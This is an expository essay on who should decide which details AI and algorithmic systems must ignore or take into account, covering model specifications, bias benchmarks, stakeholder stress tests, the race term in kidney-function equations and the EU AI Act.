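Current models differ widely in how much irrelevant wording affects them. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a gamble. A model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times to estimate the sure amount that the model considers as good as the gamble. For a player who cares only about the average payoff, that amount is 10 tokens.

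They then varied details that should not matter. They put the sure option first or second, and showed the eleven sure amounts together or separately. They also wrote 37 rewordings, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%", and 31 additions, such as a note that a financial advisor would review the answer. The table shows how far the switching point moved, in tokens.

| Model | Rewording | Added sentence | Order of options | Amounts shown together or separately |
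|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |

The paper's text describes Claude Opus 5 as more stable than the others, but these numbers measure variation, so it was the least stable. The zeros may overstate stability, because the figures for rewordings and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the variants, and every variant came from the same gamble. A model that computes the average payoff will pass this test easily, but its answers may still change with the wording when there is nothing to compute.

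In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested language models for political even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair made similar requests from opposing political perspectives, and a Claude model judged whether the responses matched in depth, engagement and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

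The gap between Llama 4 and the other models is large enough to take seriously, but the differences of one or two points among the leaders are not, particularly because one of the companies being compared designed the test and supplied the judge. The test also does not measure accuracy, so two equally misleading essays would count as even-handed.

Few users ask directly for voting advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports a one-week analysis of 250,000 conversations. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The second figure is rough because it represents a few dozen conversations at most. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stands on an issue. If a model favours one side, most of the effect would probably come through its factual answers to such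 questions, and a test built on requests for persuasive essays could miss it.

The best-known study of names, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's models on the same requests from users with different names. It found no difference in overall quality, and harmful stereotypes accounted for less than 1% of the differences that did occur. When asked for five simple projects for "ECE", the model gave Jessica projects in early childhood education and William projects in electrical and computer engineering.

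This is a small-scale version of the dispute about predictive features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the Jessicas who send this request mean early childhood education. A model that uses the name guesses right for them and gives the other 30% a stereotyped answer. A model that ignores the name could ask which meaning the user intends, or briefly cover both. A classifier has neither option because it must choose a label.

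### When the answer should differ

In many cases an assistant should answer differently for different people, and giving them the same answer would do harm. The World Health Organization's usual threshold for anaemia is 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood for men and 12 for women who are not pregnant. A reading of 12.5 therefore indicates anaemia in a man but not in a non-pregnant woman, and an assistant that interprets it the same way for both is wrong about one of them.

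Sex is irrelevant to the proof and relevant to the blood test, so a developer cannot simply list attributes to ignore. The requirement has to separate the details that matter for a particular task, r, from those that do not, s:

answer(question, r, s) = answer(question, r, s′)

The model must apply the same rule to everyone, and the rule may take r into account. The October 2025 Model Spec takes this form when it asks the model to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. That wording is sensible, but it leaves the main decision, which details are relevant, to the model and whoever trains it.

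Age raises a further problem because the model often has to guess it. OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should relate to teenagers. The developer has to decide whether it is worse for a model to respond to signs of youth and sometimes restrict an adult who writes like a teenager, or to ignore those signs and treat some children as adults.

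Part of the answer should vary with the user's expertise. A nurse and a worried parent who ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller need the same number, but the nurse may want the pharmacology and the parent may need to know when to call a doctor. Varying the explanation is harmless even if users have misdescribed themselves. Giving dangerous information only to people who say they are professionals is riskier, since anyone can claim to be one.

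OpenAI wants its models to account for a country's law, which can change the correct answer to a legal question, and a user's location, which determines which crisis line is useful. A law that requires the model to withhold facts is a harder case. An example in OpenAI's October 2025 specification requires models to describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and its censorship in China. The specification also bars local versions of ChatGPT from overriding its more important principles, except to comply with the law. OpenAI promises to disclose significant changes it makes because of local law, so users could at least learn that answers differ by country.

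Developers have recently put more emphasis on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. Remembering that someone supports the San Francisco Giants helps the model work out which team called the Giants they mean, but remembering how they vote could help it flatter them. The rules on flattery and context therefore have to establish which uses of stored information are acceptable, and worked examples are the natural way to show this. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its examples, so those examples do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

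Training for stability may also make a model less sensitive to things that do matter. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability under trivial changes, which they consider highly desirable, from consistency across different contexts, which may not be. They found that newer models tend to have more of both because they more often calculate the average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewording did not affect, was also surprisingly insensitive to legal and moral constraints in the scenarios. Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive both to these constraints and to wording. Four models are too few to show that the two kinds of sensitivity are correlated, but a developer who trains a model on pairs that should get the same answer would be wise to include pairs that should get different ones, such as the two blood tests.

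### The case for developer authority

Developers know more than outsiders about how their models fail across a very large number of conversations and which behaviours their training can produce. They can also act quickly. OpenAI revised its document on August 18, 2026 and again ten weeks later, whereas a legislature might need years to change a rule about how chatbots handle false premises.

A written specification also lets the public hold the company to what it wrote. If Maria gets a lower mark than Mike, anyone who reads the 2025 text can tell this is a fault rather than a policy. Without such a text, a company could claim after the fact that it intended any behaviour.

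Leaving the choice to an intelligent model is not obviously better. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot determine how to trade off values, and that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate where the limits should lie. This seems right for the cases above. Greater capability will give a model more information about haemoglobin, but that information does not settle whether wrongly restricting an adult is worse than wrongly trusting a child.

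### The case against it

The strongest objection to letting the developer decide is the power it gives the developer. A hospital that chooses a bad invariance affects its own patients, while a company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users can change how all of them learn about a disputed question. Those users did not elect the people who approve the specification. They can object to a published rule, but the company decides whether to change it.

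The company can also relax a rule whenever it likes. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 revision moved the section on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. The revision also removed sections in which OpenAI asked the model to be curious and to love humanity, which the company described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz regards these as values, so how a rule is treated can depend on who classifies it.

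Developers also have their own interests. One of the three goals in the 2025 text is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. That goal will often favour equal treatment, since a biased assistant is bad publicity, but it could also favour vague answers where accurate ones would anger a government or a large group of customers.

Competition limits developers' power somewhat, because a user who dislikes one assistant's politics can switch to another. But few users can detect a bias by comparing their answers with other people's. Developers can ask the public to help write the rules, and outside auditors can test assistants with paired prompts.

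A written specification also gives the developer less control than it appears to. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully follow its specification, partly because no training process can cover every situation. It has published a set of test scenarios to track how closely the models follow it. A critic who persuades a developer to change the wording still has to check whether the model's behaviour changed.

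### The US government as a customer

The US government has used its purchasing to challenge developers' authority. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

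The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, which told agencies to include the principles in their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. If an agency ends a contract for noncompliance, the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the system. These rules rest on an executive order, so a later president can withdraw them without Congress.

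The order leaves developers considerable freedom. It covers only government purchases and expresses reluctance to regulate models sold to private customers. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as their specifications, hidden instructions or test results, so a company may keep writing its own rules as long as it shows them to the buyer. It could also configure a separate version for agencies, but selling one version to everyone is cheaper. If it did that, the government's preferences would affect private users too.

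Supporters of the order can point to a real failure it cites, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. The developer had wanted variety in pictures of people, but the model also varied them where historical facts should have ruled that out. Critics can reply that the order is itself one-sided. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right, so a president has decided which departures from neutrality deserve attention.

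The two principles can also conflict. Suppose one official asks for evidence that human activity is warming the climate, and another asks for evidence that it is not. A paired test of even-handedness rewards a model for making both cases equally well. Truth-seeking requires the model to tell the second official that the evidence overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming. An agency that wants to enforce both principles has to decide which questions are politically contested and which are settled, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they write their own rules.

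## Letting affected people decide: stress tests from several stakeholders

Loan applicants and defendants suffer when a model makes mistakes, but they rarely have a say in which shifts its builders prepare it for. One way to give them a say is to let them supply examples that the model has to get right.

*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scheme for letting affected people decide which shifts a system must stay invariant to. The team, then at Meta, thinks anyone who calls a system fair should have to answer the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

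They criticize the usual practice of measuring fairness with a formula. One common formula requires a model to give positive predictions equally often in every group, but a court that tossed a coin for each defendant would satisfy it. The company that built the system often owns the model and the data, so outsiders cannot calculate the result. A model that satisfies a formula in one county may also violate it in another.

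### How the scheme works

Each party with an interest in the system collects examples with known answers, called a stress test, and sets a pass mark, which is usually a minimum accuracy. The parties can include the developer's own ethics team, activists, journalists, expert witnesses and private individuals. Lopez-Paz and colleagues call a system fair with respect to a collection of tests S if it passes all of them:

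accuracy on s ≥ pass mark of s, for every test s in S

Letting several stakeholders submit stress tests is similar to limiting the worst-case error over a set of environments, except that each stakeholder adds its own environment and sets its own limit. A test's examples determine what changes and by how much, its pass mark determines how much error is acceptable, and the choice of who may submit tests determines whose errors count.

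A test can be as small as one example. If a photo service gives one person a non-human label, its average accuracy hardly changes, but Lopez-Paz and colleagues consider that mistake enough to make the whole system unacceptable. A test also doesn't need to record anyone's race or sex. For example, testing a model on defendants from another city only requires knowing where the cases came from.

The owner of a test can keep it private from the people who train the model. If they had the examples, they could add them to the training data, and a pass would then be little evidence of how the model handles other cases. A private test returns only a score, or just "pass" or "fail", which makes the model harder to fix because engineers can't see its individual mistakes.

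A failed test starts a discussion about whether to collect better data, improve the model, narrow its use or give up on machine learning for the task. It does not automatically stop anyone from using the system.

### Three tests of one recidivism model

Lopez-Paz and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied a different definition of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for each group. The two sides argued at length about definitions but hardly discussed which defendants to apply them to.

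To see why that matters, suppose a model predicts re-arrest for every defendant who lives in the city centre and for nobody who lives in the suburbs. Each test below includes 100 defendants from each area and has a pass mark of 60%. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | City centre | Suburbs | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The county's arrest records | 50 re-arrested | 20 re-arrested | 65% | Pass |
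| Another state's arrest records | 30 re-arrested | 50 re-arrested | 40% | Fail |
| The county's defendants, with corrected labels | 60 reoffended | 60 reoffended | 50% | Fail |

In the other state, the relation between neighbourhood and re-arrest is reversed. A Florida judge may not care about that, but a court in the other state that is thinking of buying the model should.

The test with corrected labels has the same people and the same model predictions as the county's own test, and only the labels differ. Police caught 50 of the 60 reoffenders in the city centre but only 20 of the 60 in the suburbs, so the model had learned where the police make arrests. More arrest records from the same county would not reveal this.

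This test is also the hardest to supply, because nobody has a full record of the crimes that police missed. Lopez-Paz and colleagues accept that better labels can be too expensive or even impossible to collect. A defendants' group could try confidential interviews, but the provider could dispute the answers.

### What a signed prediction proves

A company that faces a complaint could quietly replace its model and then deny that the old one ever made the disputed prediction. To prevent this, Lopez-Paz and colleagues want companies to sign their predictions cryptographically:

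1. The company computes a hash of its model, which is a short code that changes if any part of the model changes.
2. It uses the hash to generate two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
3. Whenever the model makes a prediction, the company uses the private key to sign a hash of the input together with a hash of the prediction.
4. Anyone who has the input, the prediction and the public key can check that the signature matches.

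A valid signature proves that someone with the private key issued this prediction for this input. If a defendant has a signed score of "high risk", the company cannot later claim that the score was low. The company can also sign its answers to a whole stress test without publishing the examples.

The signature does not prove which model made the prediction. A company could generate its keys from one model and use them to sign the predictions of another. Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose that independent researchers, acting like expert witnesses under oath, regenerate the keys from the model and rerun the predictions. This works only if the company has recorded every source of randomness, so that the researchers can reproduce its results exactly. It also requires someone, such as a court, who can make the company cooperate.

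### Conflicting, selective and missing tests

Some tests are impossible to pass together. Suppose the available records cannot distinguish certain defendants who will reoffend from others who will not. A model using these records will flag both groups equally often, even if it decides at random. A public defender submits the cases of those who did not reoffend and requires the model to clear at least 70% of them. A victims' group submits the cases of those who did reoffend and requires the model to flag at least 70%. No model can meet both requirements without better information.

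Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect conflicts like this and deliberately offer no rule for combining the results. They think a single score would hide problems that are hard to compare, so they recommend publishing each result separately. This is sensible for reporting, but a court still has to decide whether to use the model. Under this scheme, affected people decide what the model must be tested on, but the organization running it decides how to respond to a failure, unless a public body can overrule it.

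Dishonest parties could also fabricate examples. Lopez-Paz and colleagues would allow only real cases and treat a fabricated test like false testimony in court. Parties would also sign their tests so that others could trace fakes. These rules would discourage people from inventing cases, but not from choosing them selectively. Someone could truthfully submit only the 20 cases that a model got wrong out of 10,000. The scheme allows even one-example tests, so every imperfect model will fail some possible test. A failure therefore means little unless the test's owner explains how they chose the examples. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest publishing this explanation even when the examples stay private.

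Groups with little money can collect only small tests, which are easier to dismiss because a good model can fail them by chance. If the pass mark is 70%, a model that is right 75% of the time will fail a 25-example test about 27% of the time, but will almost never fail a 1,000-example test. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect independent auditing companies to do some of the testing, but do not say who would pay for tests on behalf of poor defendants.

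Collecting data also depends on people's willingness to share it. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) asked people to compare designs for fairness monitoring that would use their data. Those who had experienced discrimination in job applications gave privacy protection less weight relative to a design's other features. They may therefore be easier to recruit, but a test using only their data would not represent all applicants.

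The hardest people to include are those who never learn that a model assessed them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues ask who could query a bank's lending system and call for laws to make testing easier. A right to query would help an organization that already suspects a problem, but not a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected their application, unless the employer also had to tell them.

### Which features people consider fair

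An easier way to involve the public is to ask which features a model may use. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. Among the 196 experienced online survey workers in the sample, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges in bail decisions, and 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's own criminal history. The figure was 68% for substance abuse, 30% for neighbourhood safety, 26% for the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% for education and behaviour at school. A majority considered five of the ten unfair, though none of them was race or sex.

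The respondents disagreed most about cause and effect, such as whether a feature makes someone more likely to break bail conditions or results from belonging to a protected group. This is a problem for anyone who wants the public to agree on a causal graph. But people who agreed about a feature's properties tended to agree on whether it was fair. A single simple formula used a person's ratings of a feature's relevance, reliability and six other properties to predict, with about 88% accuracy, whether that person would call the feature fair.

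Grgić-Hlača and colleagues find this hopeful because data might settle disagreements about facts. That may be too optimistic, since someone who dislikes the use of school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that people rated the properties similarly when the survey did not mention fairness, but they could still have had an opinion about fairness in mind.

People's answers can also change when they learn about consequences. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) found that most people opposed using race or gender to predict the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. But a model that ignores gender overestimates women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Support for using race and gender rose substantially after people read a short passage explaining that ignoring them could lead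 to more detention of Black and female defendants. The effect was similar for the general public, computer scientists and lawyers.

Stress tests have an advantage over surveys about features because they show people how the model treats actual cases. In a survey, people approve or reject an input without seeing what happens as a result.

But information does not resolve every disagreement. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and the other about bail. Participants of all political views and backgrounds approved of algorithms that treat everyone equally and condemned those that favour historically privileged groups. They were divided over algorithms that favour historically marginalized groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly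 as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as discrimination. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the racial majority disagreed about them.

Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust did not change their views of the algorithms. Lima and colleagues attribute the division among participants partly to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalized. Nyarko and colleagues used a passage describing a specific consequence of an algorithm, which may be more persuasive than a general account of injustice.

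### Public input to rules for language models

AI companies have also asked the public how language models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote principles based on input from a representative sample of US adults, then trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

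*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process is a form of majority rule, because the most popular principles govern the model even when it serves people who voted against them. An advantage of stress tests is that a minority can add one without winning a vote.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written specification, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

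The 80% figure may overstate support for the specification. The model that did the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with participants may come partly from that data rather than from the specification.

OpenAI also kept control of most of the process. It chose the prompts, prepared the answers, turned the responses into proposed rules and decided which to adopt. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It had some reason to be cautious, since people who judge one answer at a time cannot see risks such as large-scale political manipulation.

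Other projects give participants more control. *Wikibench*, which *CALMA* (2025) summarizes, lets a community build an evaluation dataset through discussion, so it comes close to a stakeholder stress test. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a council of randomly selected citizens choose a small set of constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of these constitutions to be eligible for federal contracts.

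### The Kiva workshops

A study at Kiva shows how difficult it can be to involve the people a system affects, even for an organization that wants to be fair. Kiva is a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. Its recommendation system influences which borrowers lenders see and therefore who gets money. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees to find ways of measuring whether the system is fair.

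Most participants said it was difficult to name indicators because people define fairness differently, but every group agreed on three. The most popular were how many lenders the site converts and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly complete. The groups had more trouble combining indicators into an overall judgement, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. They also struggled to say how Kiva could measure whether people felt fairly treated.

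The employees disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as a farmers' market rotates its stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders what is fair. Recommending loans similar to those a lender has funded may bring in more money for borrowers overall, but it makes some borrowers less visible.

No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers lacked access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and involving borrowers across the world raised practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. They relied instead on Kiva employees who knew these groups well, but an employee's priorities may differ from a borrower's. Some employees argued that retaining lenders is good for borrowers because it brings in more money. That is plausible, but Kiva also has its own interest in retaining lenders. A borrower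 whose loan rarely appears on the site might prefer to measure how often lenders see each loan.

Inviting everyone to comment would not necessarily solve this problem. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that the people with the most time and the loudest voices could have too much influence.

### Putting numbers on each party's interests

Stress tests leave the parties to argue over the results. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns a number to what each party gains or loses from every combination of decision and outcome. It then calculates which compromises are possible and lets the parties choose among them.

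Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender gains 1 unit if a borrower repays and loses 5 if the borrower defaults. If p is the chance of repayment, the lender profits on average when p − 5(1 − p) is above zero, or when p is above about 83%. If an applicant gains 2 units from a loan they repay and loses 3 from one they default on, they benefit on average when p is above 60%. The lender's and applicant's interests therefore conflict when p is between 60% and 83%.

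Gupta and colleagues add a "social planner", who judges how the benefits are distributed among groups of applicants. The result depends heavily on the planner's idea of justice. When the planner aimed to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, a lender in a German credit dataset that used different rules for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum benefit. Eliminating the gap between groups reduced that to below 75%. Deciding some borderline cases by lottery often narrowed the gap while reducing the lender's benefit only slightly.

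This makes compromises easier to see than a list of passed and failed tests does, but someone has to choose the numbers. If a default hurts the applicant by 8 units instead of 3, the loan benefits them only when p is above 80%, and the conflict with the lender almost disappears. Gupta and colleagues chose the numbers in their experiments and stress that their general results do not depend on the exact values. They acknowledge that people may dispute these values and recommend involving the affected parties. Borrowers know best how much a default would hurt them, but nobody asked them in these experiments or in the Kiva workshops.

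## Letting professions, regulators and courts decide

A failed stress test has consequences only if someone can impose them, and professional bodies, regulators and courts can do so to varying degrees. The network that runs the American kidney waiting list can bar every transplant hospital in the country from using a formula, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep medical software off the market.

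The case for letting public bodies choose is that an invariance requirement distributes risk among people who cannot bargain with the developer. Patients don't choose their hospital's software and have nothing to offer its maker in exchange for a different version. The conflict between patients' interests is especially clear in kidney transplants, because there are far more candidates than kidneys. A formula that moves some candidates up the list moves others down, and better engineering can't determine how to weigh one person's wait against another's.

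A public body usually has to give reasons, people can challenge it in court, and voters can replace the government behind it. It can also make everyone change at once. If each laboratory chose its own formula for estimating kidney function, a patient's place on a national waiting list could depend on where they had a blood test. But a mistake in a common rule affects everyone the rule covers, and the professional societies that often act first answer to their members rather than to voters. Both concerns apply to the removal of race from the formula that American laboratories use.

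### Race in the kidney function equation

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is the amount of blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. A widely used equation from 2009, called CKD-EPI, had this form:

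estimate = g(creatinine, age, sex) × 1.159 if the patient is recorded as Black

The equation included a race term because Black participants in the studies used to develop it had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

The estimate matters most near a threshold. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, American patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below about 20. The table gives the estimates for two 50-year-old men who both have 3.6 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood.

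| Equation | Man recorded as Black | Man not recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 19.7 | 19.7 |

Under the 2009 equation, only the second man can start to accrue waiting time. Under the other two, both can.

The change began in July 2020, when two private organizations, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, formed a task force of kidney doctors, pharmacists, geneticists, statisticians and laboratory specialists. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's six criteria, of which agreement with measured GFR was only one. The others included the availability of laboratory tests, the consequences for care and research, and how patient-centred each approach was. After ten months, the task force recommended that every American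 laboratory immediately adopt the 2021 equation. It relied mainly on a study by Lesley Inker and colleagues, who had refitted the equation without race.

Adoption was quick. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which opposes the change, reports that the Veterans Administration began requiring race-free formulas in April 2022 and the transplant network did so in July. By late October, about 70% of recent laboratory reports in a database of 167 million patients used the new equation. The article argues that the push for immediate adoption prevented any debate.

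### How accuracy changed

Inker and colleagues compared the equations' estimates with measured GFR in people whose data they had not used to fit the equations. The table gives the median errors, in the same units as GFR.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

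The 2021 equation's median error for Black participants is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and its median error for everyone else is larger. The difference between the two groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5.

Overestimating kidney function can delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list. Underestimating it can lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. The task force therefore changed which of these risks Black patients face, but did not eliminate the risk of error.

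Refitting an equation without race also means choosing how much each group's errors count. The new equation falls between the relations that hold in the two groups, closer to that of the group that supplies more data. Black people made up 31.3% of the participants whose data were used to fit the 2009 equation, compared with 13.4% of the American population, and Inker and colleagues reused those data. A sample that matched the population would probably have produced an equation more accurate for other patients and less accurate for Black patients.

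*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, measured how often estimates came within 30% of measured GFR. Equations that use only creatinine did so 82.6% of the time for Black participants and 87.2% for others. Because the analysis pooled several equations, these figures do not measure the effect of the change, but they show that creatinine is a less reliable guide to GFR for Black patients.

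### Same estimate or same meaning

The two sides want different things to stay the same. Supporters of the 2021 equation want an estimate that does not change when only the recorded race differs:

f(creatinine, age, sex, race) = f(creatinine, age, sex, race′)

Opponents want an estimate to have the same meaning in both groups:

E[measured GFR | estimate, race] = E[measured GFR | estimate, race′]

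If measured GFR differs between the groups at the same creatinine, age and sex, an equation with only these inputs can't generally satisfy both requirements. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues for the second. It claims that an estimate of 75 corresponded to essentially the same level of measured function in Black and other patients under the 2009 equation, but corresponds to very different levels under the 2021 equation. Inker's figures support the claim that the gap grew, but they also show a gap under the 2009 equation.

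The argument for the first requirement is partly moral and partly about stability. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* gives the usual reason for the change, that race is a social and political construct, not a biological one. A patient's recorded race depends on what a form asks and how the patient or a clerk answers, and someone with parents of different races may be recorded differently at different hospitals. The relation between recorded race and creatinine could easily differ between countries or change over time, so a modeller could reasonably mark it as unstable in a causal graph.

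A Dutch study shows how much the race term can affect results when an equation is used in another country. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared kidney function estimates for residents of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin with those for residents of non-African descent. The first two groups' average estimates were 3.2 to 4.6 units higher with the 2009 race term and 8.9 to 10.4 units lower without it. These are comparisons between estimates, so they don't show which version is more accurate in the Netherlands.

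Better measurement would reduce the conflict. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, and its relation to GFR appears not to depend on race. In the meta-analysis, equations that used both substances came within 30% of measured GFR for 88.1% of Black participants, although a difference between the groups remained. The cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not widely available, so some of the disagreement over race results from what laboratories are willing to pay for.

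### What followed for transplant waiting lists

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the American waiting list, banned race-based formulas on July 27, 2022. Hospitals may use any formula without a "race-based variable", according to the registry that analyses transplant data (SRTR, 2024). The OPTN therefore required invariance to race but let hospitals choose the equation. Under that wording, the 2009 equation with its race term deleted would comply, although its median error for Black participants was about twice that of the 2021 equation.

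The ban did not restore waiting time that people had already lost, so a second policy followed on January 5, 2023. Hospitals now have to check whether each candidate registered as Black or African American would have reached the threshold earlier under a race-free formula, and backdate their waiting time if so (OPTN, 2025). Using race here is consistent with banning it from the formula, because only these candidates had received the higher estimates. One patient told Good Morning America that her start date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

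The effect on transplants was positive but modest. A study by Khazanchi and colleagues, which HealthDay (2026) summarizes, analysed 181,314 candidates. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, and that the study linked the policy to a short-term increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The policy was not randomly assigned, so other changes in the same period may account for some of the increase. Many of those kidneys would presumably have gone to other candidates, since reordering the waiting list does not increase the supply of organs.

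Patients also needed old laboratory records to benefit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 of them received extra waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary records. According to OPTN (2024), a committee is monitoring outcomes such as deaths on the waiting list and the time from listing to transplant, so the network can find out whether its choice helped.

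### What the EU AI Act makes a provider state

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants or rank job candidates, to state where the system should work and show that it does. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Act does not specify which distribution shifts a system must stay invariant to. Four articles contain most of the relevant duties.

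| Article | What the provider must do | What the provider largely chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand | The metrics, the thresholds and how much risk may remain |
| 10 | Use data that represent the intended population and take account of the place and context of use | The intended purpose, and how close a match is close enough |
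| 13 | Give users the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and robustness, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them | Which circumstances are foreseeable |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life | What level is appropriate |

Regulators can dispute any of these choices, but the provider makes them first.

Suppose a company sells a model that scores applicants for consumer loans and states that the model is for employed adults in Germany. Article 10 requires data that suit these borrowers. Under Article 13, the company would probably have to warn lenders that a recession could make the scores less accurate. Article 15 requires the model to be resilient to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, but gives no figure for how severe a recession it must withstand. One company could prepare for a rise in unemployment of two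 percentage points and another for a rise of six, and both could argue that they had complied. Article 15 also doesn't specify whether the score, its relation to actual repayment or the error rate must stay the same.

A provider can make its task easier by stating a narrow purpose, since a model for employed adults in Germany has to handle fewer shifts than one for all of Europe. But lenders have to follow the instructions for use, so a narrow purpose also means fewer customers. That gives the provider some reason to test the model under a wider range of conditions.

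Technical standards are supposed to make these duties concrete. If a system follows a European standard that the EU has recognized for a duty, regulators presume that the system meets that duty. A standard could prescribe how to select test conditions and what to record about failures. It is unlikely to specify how severe a recession a system must handle, because the same standard has to work for loans, hiring and exams.

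So far, the standards have added little. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a company organizes and documents its work. The others, including those on data and robustness, are still in development.

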